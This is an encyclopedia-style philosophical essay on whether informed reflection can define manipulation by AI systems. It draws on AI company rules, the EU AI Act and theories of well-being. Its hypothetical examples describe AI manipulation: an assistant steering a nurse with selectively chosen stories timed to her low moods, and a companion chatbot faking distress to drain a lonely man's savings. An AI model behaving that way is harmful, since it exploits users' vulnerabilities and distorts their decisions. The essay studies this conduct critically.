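# Can informed reflection serve as a standard for AI manipulation?

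## Manipulation and the test of informed reflection

Manipulation is influence over what a person believes, feels or does that is neither force nor honest persuasion. A shop assistant manipulates a customer by pretending that other buyers want the last pair of shoes, and a friend does it by sulking until he gets his way. Philosophers long treated manipulation as a side issue in debates about consent. Part of the recent interest in it comes from technology, especially AI systems that talk with people and advise them.

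The reflection test is one way to tell manipulation from acceptable influence. Under this test, an influence is manipulative if the person influenced would reject it when informed and reflecting well. Versions of the test appear in AI companies' rules for their models, and European law has related wording. The test also resembles an older family of ethical theories, according to which what is good for a person is what she would want with full information, and it may share their problems.

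### Three families of definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups definitions of manipulation into three rough families, which treat it as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Subliminal advertising is the model case of bypassing reason. If a message too brief to notice could make people buy a drink (it almost certainly can't, at least not in the way popular accounts suggest), it would work without any input from their judgement. Few real influences work this way. Guilt trips and nagging pass through the target's deliberation, often openly, so a strict reading of "bypass" excludes them. A looser reading, on which any non-rational influence counts, is far too broad. It would include a graphic film about texting at the wheel, an invitation to imagine yourself in the victim's place, and a good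 suit at a job interview. Some philosophers would therefore widen "reason" to include emotions. But then the definition no longer separates fair emotional appeals from unfair ones, which was its main purpose.

Trickery theorists' favourite example of a manipulator is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who leads Othello into false beliefs, groundless suspicion and murderous jealousy. The theory generalises from lying, which plants a false belief, to planting any faulty state of mind, such as guilt out of proportion to the offence or attention fixed on the wrong thing. It has trouble with the teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager hides nothing and the parent who gives in need not believe anything false.

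The view that manipulation is a form of pressure, somewhere between persuasion and coercion, easily explains why nagging is manipulative. In the standard example, from medical ethics, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it, intimidated but unconvinced. But Iago can manipulate Othello without pressuring him at all. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is enough for manipulation, and allow that there are other kinds. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation.

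### Why ask the person influenced?

Two examples from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein show the appeal of letting the people affected judge an influence for themselves, instead of listing which emotions it may use. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) describes a government that puts frightening pictures of illness on cigarette packets, and a father who presses his adult child to visit by recalling the burdens of parenthood and hinting that he may not live much longer. Both appeal to emotion. Yet a smoker who knows the facts and thinks them over calmly may well accept the pictures, because the danger really is frightening. A child who discovers that the father is in excellent health will probably judge the hint more harshly.

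Sunstein's own definition depends on whether an influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity for reflection. But he adds that the distinguishing mark of manipulation is often "a justified sense of ex post betrayal", which the target feels afterwards. The word "justified" matters because people also feel betrayed by honest advice that turned out badly. Informed reflection offers a way to define it, by counting the sense of betrayal as justified if the target would still feel it after learning the facts and thinking carefully.

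Fiction is a useful test case for definitions of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss a definition for language models that combines bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and further repercussions. Those who proposed the definition conceded that it might wrongly classify a story that plays on the emotions as manipulative. Readers of a sad novel mostly know what the novelist is doing and want her to continue, so the novel isn't manipulative under the reflection test.

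The other attraction concerns intent. Most accounts of manipulation require a manipulator who acts intentionally. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) borrows an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend and explains that she didn't realise she was doing it. The apology sounds odd because manipulation seems like something one does on purpose. But a program that tries out many notifications and screen layouts, and keeps whichever ones hold users longest, may settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulative if a designer had picked them, even though no designer did. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways an AI assistant could come to manipulate without its developers intending it, including a badly specified training objective, personalisation that builds trust,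 and design aimed at keeping people engaged.

In principle, an evaluator could look for intent inside the system, using formal definitions that Carroll and colleagues review. Under one definition, roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and no alternative had higher expected utility, as calculated from the system's own world model and goals. To apply this, the evaluator needs access to the world model and goals, which tend to be implicit and hard to extract in a language model. The reflection test seems to make this search unnecessary because it concerns the target's verdict rather than the system's intent.

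Defining manipulation by harm would avoid the question of intent, but it requires a baseline for measuring harm. The person's state before the influence is the obvious choice but a poor one, because people change anyway, and often for the better, as when a news service corrects their beliefs. An informed person can say which of the changes she welcomes.

### Goodin's "putative will"

The political theorist Robert Goodin gave an early form of the idea in his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*. To decide whether an interference is manipulative, he asked whether it is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the "putative will" of those subject to it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, takes a person's putative will to be the decision she would have made without the manipulation. On this reading, Goodin's second question is about a baseline counterfactual, not about what the person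 would endorse. A patient who plans to refuse an operation, but changes her mind when the surgeon explains the risks of waiting, departs from her baseline and may be grateful for it. Under Goodin's test, the surgeon's explanation avoids being manipulative only because it isn't deceptive.

Robert Wechsler, writing about the book in City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, reads "putative" as "assumed" and wonders how anyone could assume what the public wills. He also points out that the worst political manipulation often meets no resistance because people don't know about it. If someone doesn't know she is being manipulated, her silence is weak evidence that she wouldn't object. We have to ask whether she would object if she knew the facts, which leads from Goodin's question to the reflection test.

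Unlike Goodin's account, the reflection test does not require deception. Noggle doubts that requirement, citing cases like the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential campaign, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Many writers treat the advertisement as a standard example of political manipulation, yet its appeal to fear does not seem deceptive. A voter who knew everything relevant about the candidates could still reject being frightened into a vote.

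### The test as a schema

With the parts labelled, the test looks like this:

> An influence I on a person S is manipulative if and only if S, given information K and reflecting by procedure P, would reject I.

Taken literally, the "if and only if" is too strong in both directions. People would reject a mugger's threat on reflection, but the threat is coercion, not manipulation. They might also reject the attentions of someone who keeps offering sound arguments after they have asked him to stop, though he is more annoying than manipulative. Conversely, the philosopher Sarah Buss has argued that an autonomous person would not rationally refuse all manipulation. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through manipulative behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that defenders of autonomy could reply that the manipulation such a person would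 consent to is not the wrongful kind. This reply seems right, but it narrows the claim. The schema works best as a test for objectionable manipulation, applied to influences already known to fall short of coercion.

Even within those limits, the test is incomplete. Someone has to decide who reflects, what she knows, how she reflects, whether she judges the influence or its outcome, and whether she must approve or merely not object. An example shows how much the result depends on these choices.

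Dana, a nurse, asks an AI assistant whether to leave her job for a music course abroad. Over several weeks, the assistant tells her true stories about people who made similar changes and flourished, but none about people who failed. It encourages her most on evenings when she is low. Dana decides to go. While abroad, she comes to care less about security and more about playing music, and she is glad she went.

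### Five choices, several verdicts

Dana's actual self is Dana as she is when the influence reaches her, a tired nurse with a steady wage. Her reflecting self is Dana with the information and quality of thought that the test requires. We could construct that reflecting self from the nurse or from the musician she became. The nurse, once informed, may say that she did not want software working on her at the end of a bad shift, while the musician may say that it was the push she needed. Gabriel and colleagues class choosing a career as "transformative", meaning that some of the relevant knowledge comes only after the choice and that the chooser's values change along the way. So the two Danas may disagree without either being mistaken. Sunstein looks for a sense of betrayal after the fact, which makes the musician the one who reflects. She feels none, so by that standard the assistant did not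 manipulate her.

What Dana knows can matter as much. Suppose K holds only facts about the decision, such as the fees, the share of graduates who earn a living from music, and the experiences of people who came home and went back to nursing. Dana may decide that the course is still worth it and find nothing to reject, because she doesn't know that the assistant chose its stories selectively or that its encouragement depended on her moods. If K includes those facts too, she has something to object to. Her answer may change again if she also learns why the assistant behaved that way. She will probably be angrier if its training rewarded it for keeping users in conversation than if it had simply noticed that she talks most openly when she is low.

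The question of intent comes back here. Jongepier and Klenk discuss a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. The voters' reasons are sound. If they would resent anything on learning the full story, it would be his purpose in using them. An evaluator who hoped to avoid investigating a machine's purposes must therefore either investigate them anyway or leave them out of K and explain why a person doesn't need to know them.

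The result depends on how Dana reflects. If she sets her moods aside and works through a list of costs and chances, the assistant's timing will look like an abuse of weakness. But a nurse can learn something from dreading her shifts. If the procedure has her recall those evenings vividly and picture ten more years of them, she may conclude that the assistant spoke up at the right moment. Moral persuasion often works this way, as when someone asks you to imagine being on the receiving end. Whoever chooses P therefore has to say how much weight a feeling may carry, which reopens part of the dispute about emotion that the test was meant to avoid.

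Dana can also be glad that she went and still resent how it came about. The assistant then passes if the evaluator asks her about the outcome, but may well fail if the evaluator asks about the influence. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish views that define manipulation by its outcome from views that define it by its process. They argue that no end state can fully characterise manipulation, because people can reach the same end state by many routes, only some of them manipulative. That is a good reason to have Dana judge the influence, as the schema does, though she may want to weigh the outcome in her judgement. Another option is a process standard, a rule about how an influence works that leaves out what the person would endorse. Such a rule could simply prohibit selective evidence and appeals timed to low moods.

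The baseline counterfactual does not settle Dana's case either. If she would have stayed at the hospital had she never opened the assistant, then it made a difference to her life, but so does good advice. If she would have left anyway, then on Noggle's reading of Goodin, nothing happened contrary to her putative will, yet she could still object that the assistant kept the failures from her.

The last choice is between "would reject" and "would not endorse". Suppose that Dana, fully informed, neither approves of what the assistant did nor minds it much. Under the schema as written, the influence is not manipulative, because she does not reject it. If the schema said "would not endorse" instead, the same influence would be manipulative. The problem with this stricter wording is that people are indifferent to many influences, such as the music in a shop or a colleague's good mood, and few of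 these are manipulation. The problem with "would reject" is that people stop minding what they are used to. A user who has come to expect every app to influence her moods may not object to one more.

With only two settings for each choice, there would be 32 different tests. The musician, who knows how her life turned out but little about the assistant, says no when asked whether she objects to having gone. The nurse, who knows how the assistant chose which stories to tell and on which evenings, says no when asked whether she approves of being steered like that. The same conversations therefore count as manipulation by the nurse's answer but not by the musician's.

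## Reflection tests in AI company rules and European law

People who write rules for real AI systems have to make the same choices, and most leave some of them unstated. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave. Both documents use the idea of what a person would endorse on reflection, but Anthropic's defines manipulation in other terms, and OpenAI's applies the idea to the user's own requests. The test in European law is what a person would have decided without the influence, which is easy to mistake for what she would endorse.

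### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and intends its other guidance to be consistent with it. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, so most of the document's tests are considerations for a model to weigh, not definitions to apply mechanically.

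The clearest reflection test in the constitution is about reliance. Claude should not encourage people to depend on it when this isn't in their genuine interest, and reliance is acceptable when a person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it, unless she has said that she wants to become a better programmer. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

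In the schema's terms, the influence is a habit of dependence, the person who reflects is the user, and the required attitude is endorsement, the stricter of the two wordings. But the programming example suggests a weaker requirement, since a person who doesn't want a coding lesson may simply not mind relying on Claude for code, without having considered and approved of it. The clause also doesn't specify what she should know or how she should reflect. In practice, Claude has to work from what she has said about her aims and what it can reasonably infer.

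What is in someone's "genuine interest" can also differ from what he "would endorse on reflection". A lonely man might know all about the effects of confiding in a chatbot, think it over, and still prefer it to the trouble of making friends. He endorses the reliance, yet it may be bad for him. This conflict could not arise if a person's good were defined as what he would want if fully informed, but the constitution doesn't adopt that definition. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and suggest that it draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. People commonly regard flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. Claude can apply these judgements about kinds of conduct without working out what this particular man would endorse.

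The constitution defines deception in terms of consent, as the attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". Either actual or hypothetical consent is therefore enough to rule out deception. A user who asks for a murder mystery has agreed to be misled about the culprit, and a guest at a surprise party would presumably have agreed if someone could have asked her without spoiling it. The test for hypothetical consent assumes that the person understands what is happening, but doesn't require her to reflect well. Taken alone, it would let Claude praise a bad novel to a writer who would rather be flattered, but Anthropic separately tells Claude not to tell even white lies.

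Manipulation is defined differently, as an attempt to influence beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. This is a process standard, and like other standards based on bypassing reason, it has trouble accounting for guilt trips and nagging. The word "illegitimate" helps exclude harmless non-rational influences, but someone still has to decide which means are legitimate.

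This definition comes with a warning sign. If Claude is influencing someone in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects her to be upset about if she learns of it, this is "a red flag" for manipulation. The second condition resembles a reflection test but involves little reflection, since the person learns only that Claude influenced her in a certain way, and reacts. Being upset is a form of objection, so influence that she is indifferent to passes this test, although it fails the reliance clause as worded.

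As a warning sign, the person's predicted reaction makes up for some of what the definition misses. A guilt trip may not bypass anyone's reason, but most people would be annoyed to learn that software had planned one. The sign will also produce false alarms. A patient may be upset to learn that her doctor rehearsed how to break bad news to her, even though rehearsing was kind. That is a good reason to treat the reaction as evidence and leave the definition unchanged. A more awkward problem is that the model predicts the reaction to its own conduct, so a model that is badly wrong about people will get few warnings.

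Dana's assistant would do badly under these rules. Its stories were true, but together they gave her a false idea of how such moves usually turn out. She hadn't agreed to that, and probably wouldn't have if she had understood how the assistant was choosing the stories. The timing of its encouragement should have been a red flag. Her later approval as a musician doesn't help the assistant much, because a model checking its own conduct during those weeks can only consider Dana as she is then, still a nurse.

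### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values as a way to guide models in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This standard concerns a person's abilities, so an influence could meet it whether or not she approved of the influence.

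Manipulation itself appears among the Spec's "red-line principles", the commitments that OpenAI makes about all uses of its models. In the version of a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) undertook not to allow its models to be used for manipulation, for "undermining human autonomy" or for eroding participation in civic life. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these red lines unchanged. They name manipulation without giving a test for it. (The new version also lists "third-party manipulation" among its sources of risk, but there the worry is about outsiders manipulating the model.)

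OpenAI's rules on steering users are more specific. In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI said the aim was to help people make their own best decisions while "avoiding steering users with an agenda". The 2025 version counted psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering. This is a process standard, and it fits Dana's case closely because an assistant that tells only success stories is emphasising selectively, whatever she later thinks of the result. It would still matter whether the assistant was pursuing an agenda or had just picked its stories badly.

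OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the rewrite, adds two commitments about the company's own aims. OpenAI promises not to use its hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. It also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. An outsider can't easily check either commitment from a single conversation. The qualification about time on site also raises again the question of who decides what benefits the user, and the user's own reflective judgement might be used to answer it.

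The October 2026 text does appeal to endorsement on reflection in its guidance on interpreting users' requests. Mowshowitz summarises one instruction this way: GPT (OpenAI's name for its models) should check with a user when it expects that she might not endorse her request on reflection. A longer passage he quotes specifies some of what Anthropic's reliance clause leaves open. GPT should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to "an opportunity to think more deliberately". The first two describe what she would know when reflecting, and the third gives a little detail about how she would reflect.

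OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. GPT can point this out and help her think about it, but it may not treat its prediction of her eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's stated reason is that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. Anthropic has a similar worry, and Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

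So under the Spec, what the user would think on reflection can give GPT a reason to speak up, but the decision stays with her. This is a more modest use of hypothetical reflection than the reflection test, which would treat the prediction as a verdict. The user is also reconsidering her email, whereas the reflection test would have her judge how GPT influenced her. The two can overlap, because raising considerations is itself a way to influence someone. If Dana's assistant had "helped her reflect" by raising only the considerations in favour of leaving, it would have been steering her while appearing to follow this rule.

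Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so are little help with hard cases. The email seems to be one of these, because most people have regretted something they wrote in anger, usually by the next morning, and waiting is almost no trouble. Dana's doubts, though, might take years to resolve, and her values would change in the meantime.

The new rules on personal context come closer to her situation. A model's memory of past conversations can show when its user is tired or unhappy. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article on the update, describes how GPT should use such information. GPT should not use context merely because it is available. It should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred, and it should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. If Dana says after a terrible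 shift that she can't stand the hospital, GPT should not assume from then on that she wants to leave.

KIberblick reports two further rules that bear on manipulation more directly. The first is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. The baseline here is the answer that the same user would have received from a model with no information about her, but the rule compares the quality of the answers, not what she would have done. The second is that GPT should answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. This would let Dana find out that the assistant's encouragement followed her moods, if she thought to ask.

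### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025. The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), covers manipulation and prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system if it meets all of several conditions.

The system must first use either a subliminal technique that works beyond a person's consciousness or one that is "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". This is a process standard, and it excludes most ordinary influence. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply "purposefully" to what a technique is designed to do or objectively aims at, although the word seems to require intent. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. Under this reading, a system that picked up manipulative behavior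 in training can be covered even if nobody intended it.

Next, the technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision. Changing someone's mind isn't enough. The surgeon's explanation improves the patient's ability to decide, so it falls outside the ban. The Act sorts such cases by this condition rather than by deception, as Goodin did, so a technique can meet the condition without involving any false statement, as a subliminal message would.

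The impairment must then cause the person to take a decision that she "would not have otherwise taken". This is a baseline counterfactual. Because the sentence ties the decision to the impairment, the better comparison is with Dana using the same assistant without the selective stories and the well-timed encouragement. If she would still have left the hospital, this condition is not met, however badly the assistant behaved. Comparing her decision with what she would have done without any AI system would be too broad, because even a perfectly honest assistant would meet the condition if she would have stayed without it.

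Finally, the distorted decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person making it or to someone else. The guidelines include physical, psychological and financial harm, and take account of how severe and lasting it is. The recital explaining the ban adds that harm can accumulate over time and does not have to be intended.

None of these conditions depends on what the person would endorse, so the Act and the reflection test can disagree. Suppose that Dana learns everything, is furious about how the assistant influenced her, and would certainly have stayed at the hospital had it been straightforward with her. She is also happy abroad and making a living. On reflection she rejects the influence, but without significant harm the assistant does not breach Article 5(1)(a). Now suppose that a companion chatbot fakes distress whenever a lonely man tries to log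 off, and he spends his savings on extra hours with it. He later learns how the trick worked, thinks it over calmly, and says the companionship was worth the money. Under the reflection test, the chatbot did not manipulate him. His approval is not a condition under the Act, and a regulator could well find a manipulative technique, an impaired decision, hours that he would not otherwise have bought, and a serious financial loss.

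The law does consider agreement at one point, where the recital exempts lawful medical practice, including psychological treatment, that follows medical standards such as the patient's explicit consent. This is actual consent, usually given before treatment starts, so it is a form of prior authorisation. A therapist cannot rely on what the patient would have said if asked.

The guidelines come nearer to the reflection test when they distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. They describe manipulation as mostly covert, leading people to decisions that they might not have made if fully aware of the influences on them. Here the comparison is with a person who knows about the influence, which is more than Article 5(1)(a) itself mentions. But it still concerns what she would have decided. Someone fully aware that a film about texting at the wheel is designed to frighten her may put her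 phone away anyway, and someone else may keep texting out of irritation, while thinking the film entirely fair. (Whether telling people about an influence is a good test of it is a separate problem, since the telling can change how the influence works.)

### The average consumer

The AI Act's wording about informed decisions is almost the same as wording in an older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has been the EU's general law against unfair selling since 2005. The directive defines material distortion as appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so causing the consumer to take a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that they would not have taken otherwise. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act draw on this directive.

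The directive's usual reference point, however, is the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A court generally asks whether a practice is likely to distort that person's decision, and doesn't need to find out what any actual customer would have done. National courts judge for themselves how such a person would typically react, taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account, and the directive does not require them to carry out a survey.

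The average consumer somewhat resembles the reflecting self, since both are informed and careful, but raising the standard of information tends to protect people less under the consumer test and more under the reflection test. In the consumer test, the court asks whether a practice would work on the average consumer. The better informed and more careful he is, the harder he is to mislead, and the fewer practices count as unfair. The reflecting self judges an influence that may already have worked on her actual self. If she knows more about how it worked, she will often find more to object to.

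European law has softened the first of these effects. When a practice targets a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable, for instance because of age or credulity, courts use the average member of that group. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice also held that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's judgement. But any average is a poor standard for an assistant that adapts to one person. Dana received encouragement on her worst evenings, and it might not have affected a typical user, or even a typical nurse. Article 5(1)(a) is better suited because it refers to the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons".

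An annex to the consumer law directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the buyer. A court can find these practices unfair without considering the average consumer or guessing what anyone would otherwise have bought. However, the list covers only practices that someone foresaw and included.

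### Authentic endorsement in the Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, returns to endorsement, using authentic endorsement to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. The word "authentic" is needed because a target may approve of everything a successful manipulator did, like the man who doesn't regret what happened to his savings. But a person's own verdict can't settle whether his endorsement is authentic, because that depends partly on the process that led him to it.

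The table sorts the main provisions by the kind of question each one poses.

| Text | Endorsement or consent | Absence of objection | Baseline | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Acceptable reliance; consent to false beliefs | Warning sign for manipulation | | Definition of manipulation |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The user's own request, as a reason to check with her | | Quality of answers without personalisation | No steering with an agenda (earlier versions) |
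| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | | | A decision not otherwise taken, with significant harm | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | | | The average consumer's decision | List of banned practices |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Authentic endorsement, for rational persuasion | | | |

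## Full-information accounts of the good and what the test borrows from them

Philosophers appealed to an informed, reflective version of a person long before AI companies did, mostly to explain what is good for that person. One old view, subjectivism about well-being, is that something is good for a person because she wants it or likes it. On this view, a week's sailing is good for someone who wants or likes it, but a person who hates boats misses nothing by not going.

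The obvious difficulty is that people often mistakenly want things that would do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. People also fail to want things that would benefit them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, though she would love it if she tried it.

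On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. This corrects for her mistakes without replacing her judgment with someone else's. For example, calling off a wedding is good for the bride if she would call it off herself knowing how the marriage would turn out. John Stuart Mill had earlier proposed a related idea, that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. In the twentieth century, John Rawls, John Harsanyi and R. M. Hare each endorsed or developed a version of the full-information account.

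### Three ways to correct a desire

Henry Sidgwick set out the classic version in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. If we want to explain "good" in terms of desire, he wrote, we should look at what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. Applied to a whole life, a person's good is what she would want now if she foresaw all the consequences of every course open to her and fully imagined them. Sidgwick therefore corrects foresight and imagination, and his question is what the person, so corrected, wants for herself. The emotional part of the forecast matters. A bride who could recite the divorce statistics for couples like hers, but couldn't picture the silence at breakfast, would not have it. (Sidgwick himself didn't stop there. He thought that calling something a person's good also implies that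 reason tells her to pursue it, which no prediction about her desires can supply.)

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), replaced the perfect forecast with a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, and a desire is rational if it would survive this process or result from it. No therapist praises or scolds her, because only the information is supposed to change her desires. Brandt limits that information to logic and what the science of the day accepts or publicly accessible evidence supports, so it falls short of full information. A fact is relevant only if dwelling on it would make a difference to the desire.

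A man might crave a prestigious job because his parents were warm to him only when he won prizes. If he often reminds himself that his parents are dead and that the work bores him, the craving may wear off. If it doesn't, perhaps because it took hold too early, Brandt has to count it as rational, a consequence he accepted. His theory depends only on which desires remain after this correction, not on any opinion the corrected person might give.

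A fully informed person needs different things from an ignorant one (she has no use for a guidebook, for instance), so what she wants for herself may be a poor guide to what is good for her actual self. Peter Railton (1986) instead asks what she would want her actual self to want, which makes her an ideal advisor. This change also addresses the conditional fallacy, the mistake of analysing a fact in terms of a condition that would change that fact.

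His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk will make him feel worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even if he weren't thirsty himself. Railton gives the idealized person full knowledge and a vivid imagination, and removes errors of thought and failures to choose sensible means. The person's basic motivations may change in response, but Railton doesn't correct them directly. If he did, he thought, something might count as good for a person even though it could never appeal to him, however much he knew.

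The reflection test is closest to Railton's version. An evaluator who applies it to Dana, the nurse whose assistant told her only success stories, asks whether informed Dana objects to the assistant telling the tired nurse those stories the way it did. The evaluator doesn't ask whether informed Dana would like to hear the stories herself, since they would have little effect on someone who also knows about the failures.

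### Why correct desires at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argued that full-information accounts can't explain their central step. He starts with the example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the watch's battery and have its mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch will track it more reliably. But if the reading on your watch determined the time, you would have no reason to improve the watch, since any reading would be correct.

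Desires raise the same problem. If the marriage would be good for the bride because she wants it, it is hard to see why anyone should care what she would want with better information. If her informed desires matter because they are a more reliable guide to what is good for her, then something other than her desires makes it good. A subjectivist seems to have to choose between actual desires, which give absurd results, and corrected desires, which subjectivism gives no reason to prefer.

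Enoch considers other replies to his objection. One is that corrected desires give the right answers. He responds that a theory needs more in its favour than that, because people could construct any number of theories to fit the answers they already accept. Another is that we trust our desires more when we know what we are choosing, and try to imagine a job before taking it. Enoch agrees, but thinks the best explanation is that people take themselves to be discovering something about value that was already true. He leaves one reply open, which is to say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and to offer a replacement for it. Sobel points out that this concession is larger than it sounds, because Brandt and Railton both offered their theories in roughly that spirit.

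Sobel's main reply is that the correction does track independent facts, but these are facts about what the options are like, not about which option is good. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the organisers have her rinse her mouth between flavours, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They don't need any idea of which flavour should win, because they only want her to respond to what each one really tastes like. Similarly, a woman who wants to marry a man she has badly misjudged wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. An informed desire, Sobel says, is "more genuinely" for its object, and a subjectivist has every reason to prefer such desires.

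He also doubts Enoch's suspicion that theorists idealize in order to reach answers they already believe. Critics often complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, and a theorist who wanted particular answers would surely have chosen a standard with more predictable results.

I think Sobel is right that subjectivists can have a reason of their own to correct ignorance. But he admits that this reason depends on the forecast being possible, and he, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb had each argued in earlier work that nobody could have such a forecast for every life open to her. The reason also has little bearing on other corrections, such as making the person calmer or more consistent. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

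Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked a difference between two uses of idealization. As Kelley (2021) explains in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, a theory can replace a person's actual values with the ones she would have if informed, or it can use the informed state to find out what she already values. Dorsey wants only the second. Someone might believe that being a philosopher would be good for him because he expects fame and fortune. He doesn't value philosophy as it really is, and would say so once he had considered what the life involves. For Dorsey, to value something is to believe that it is good for oneself, provided that the belief would survive full consideration and fit with one's other beliefs about one's good. A person's actual values therefore still determine what is good for her, and idealization only reveals them.

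Kelley objects with the case of Felicity, a philosophy professor who becomes convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She then has a happy marriage, close friends and a gift for the piano, and dies painlessly at eighty-five. Her beliefs are coherent and no amount of consideration would change them, so Dorsey's theory implies that nothing in those years benefited her. That is very hard to believe, but it counts more against his account of valuing as belief than against his distinction between the two jobs.

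Enoch's question applies to the reflection test too. If Dana's rejection is what makes the assistant's conduct manipulative, why not ask Dana as she is, chatting to it contentedly after a shift? Sobel's answer works well here. Dana is content with an adviser she believes is giving her a fair picture, and the assistant wasn't doing that, so she isn't content with the influence she actually received. But the test also requires her to reflect well. Suppose she learns everything and is furious at that influence. It isn't clear why the milder view she might reach after a calm weekend should replace her fury. Saying that calm people are better at recognising manipulation would assume that manipulation exists independently of anyone's verdict, which is Enoch's point. A follower of Dorsey could say instead that over the weekend she discovers what she minded all along.

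### A less than ideal judge

Another response to the critics is to require less information. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes theories based on actual preferences from those based on "ideal" preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends a position between the two, based on informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their options. These preferences must also be reasonably consistent, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water usually prefers tea to water. Both requirements come in degrees, and Fumagalli lets them vary with the person and the choice.

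Economists such as Robert Sugden see no psychological reason to believe there is a consistent, rational chooser inside each of us. Fumagalli replies that a theory can set conditions on preferences without assuming such an agent exists. He points to a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which counts one option as clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices change with irrelevant features of the setting, the method leaves open which option is better, unless she has demonstrably misunderstood her options.

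Another objection is that researchers can't reconstruct informed preferences, because different evidence supports different reconstructions. Fumagalli grants the difficulty but thinks critics exaggerate it. If the price someone would pay for a holiday depends on the seller's description, an economist may still be able to set a plausible range. Researchers can also ask factual questions to check whether people understand a choice, and experiments show that many people revise inconsistent choices once they notice them.

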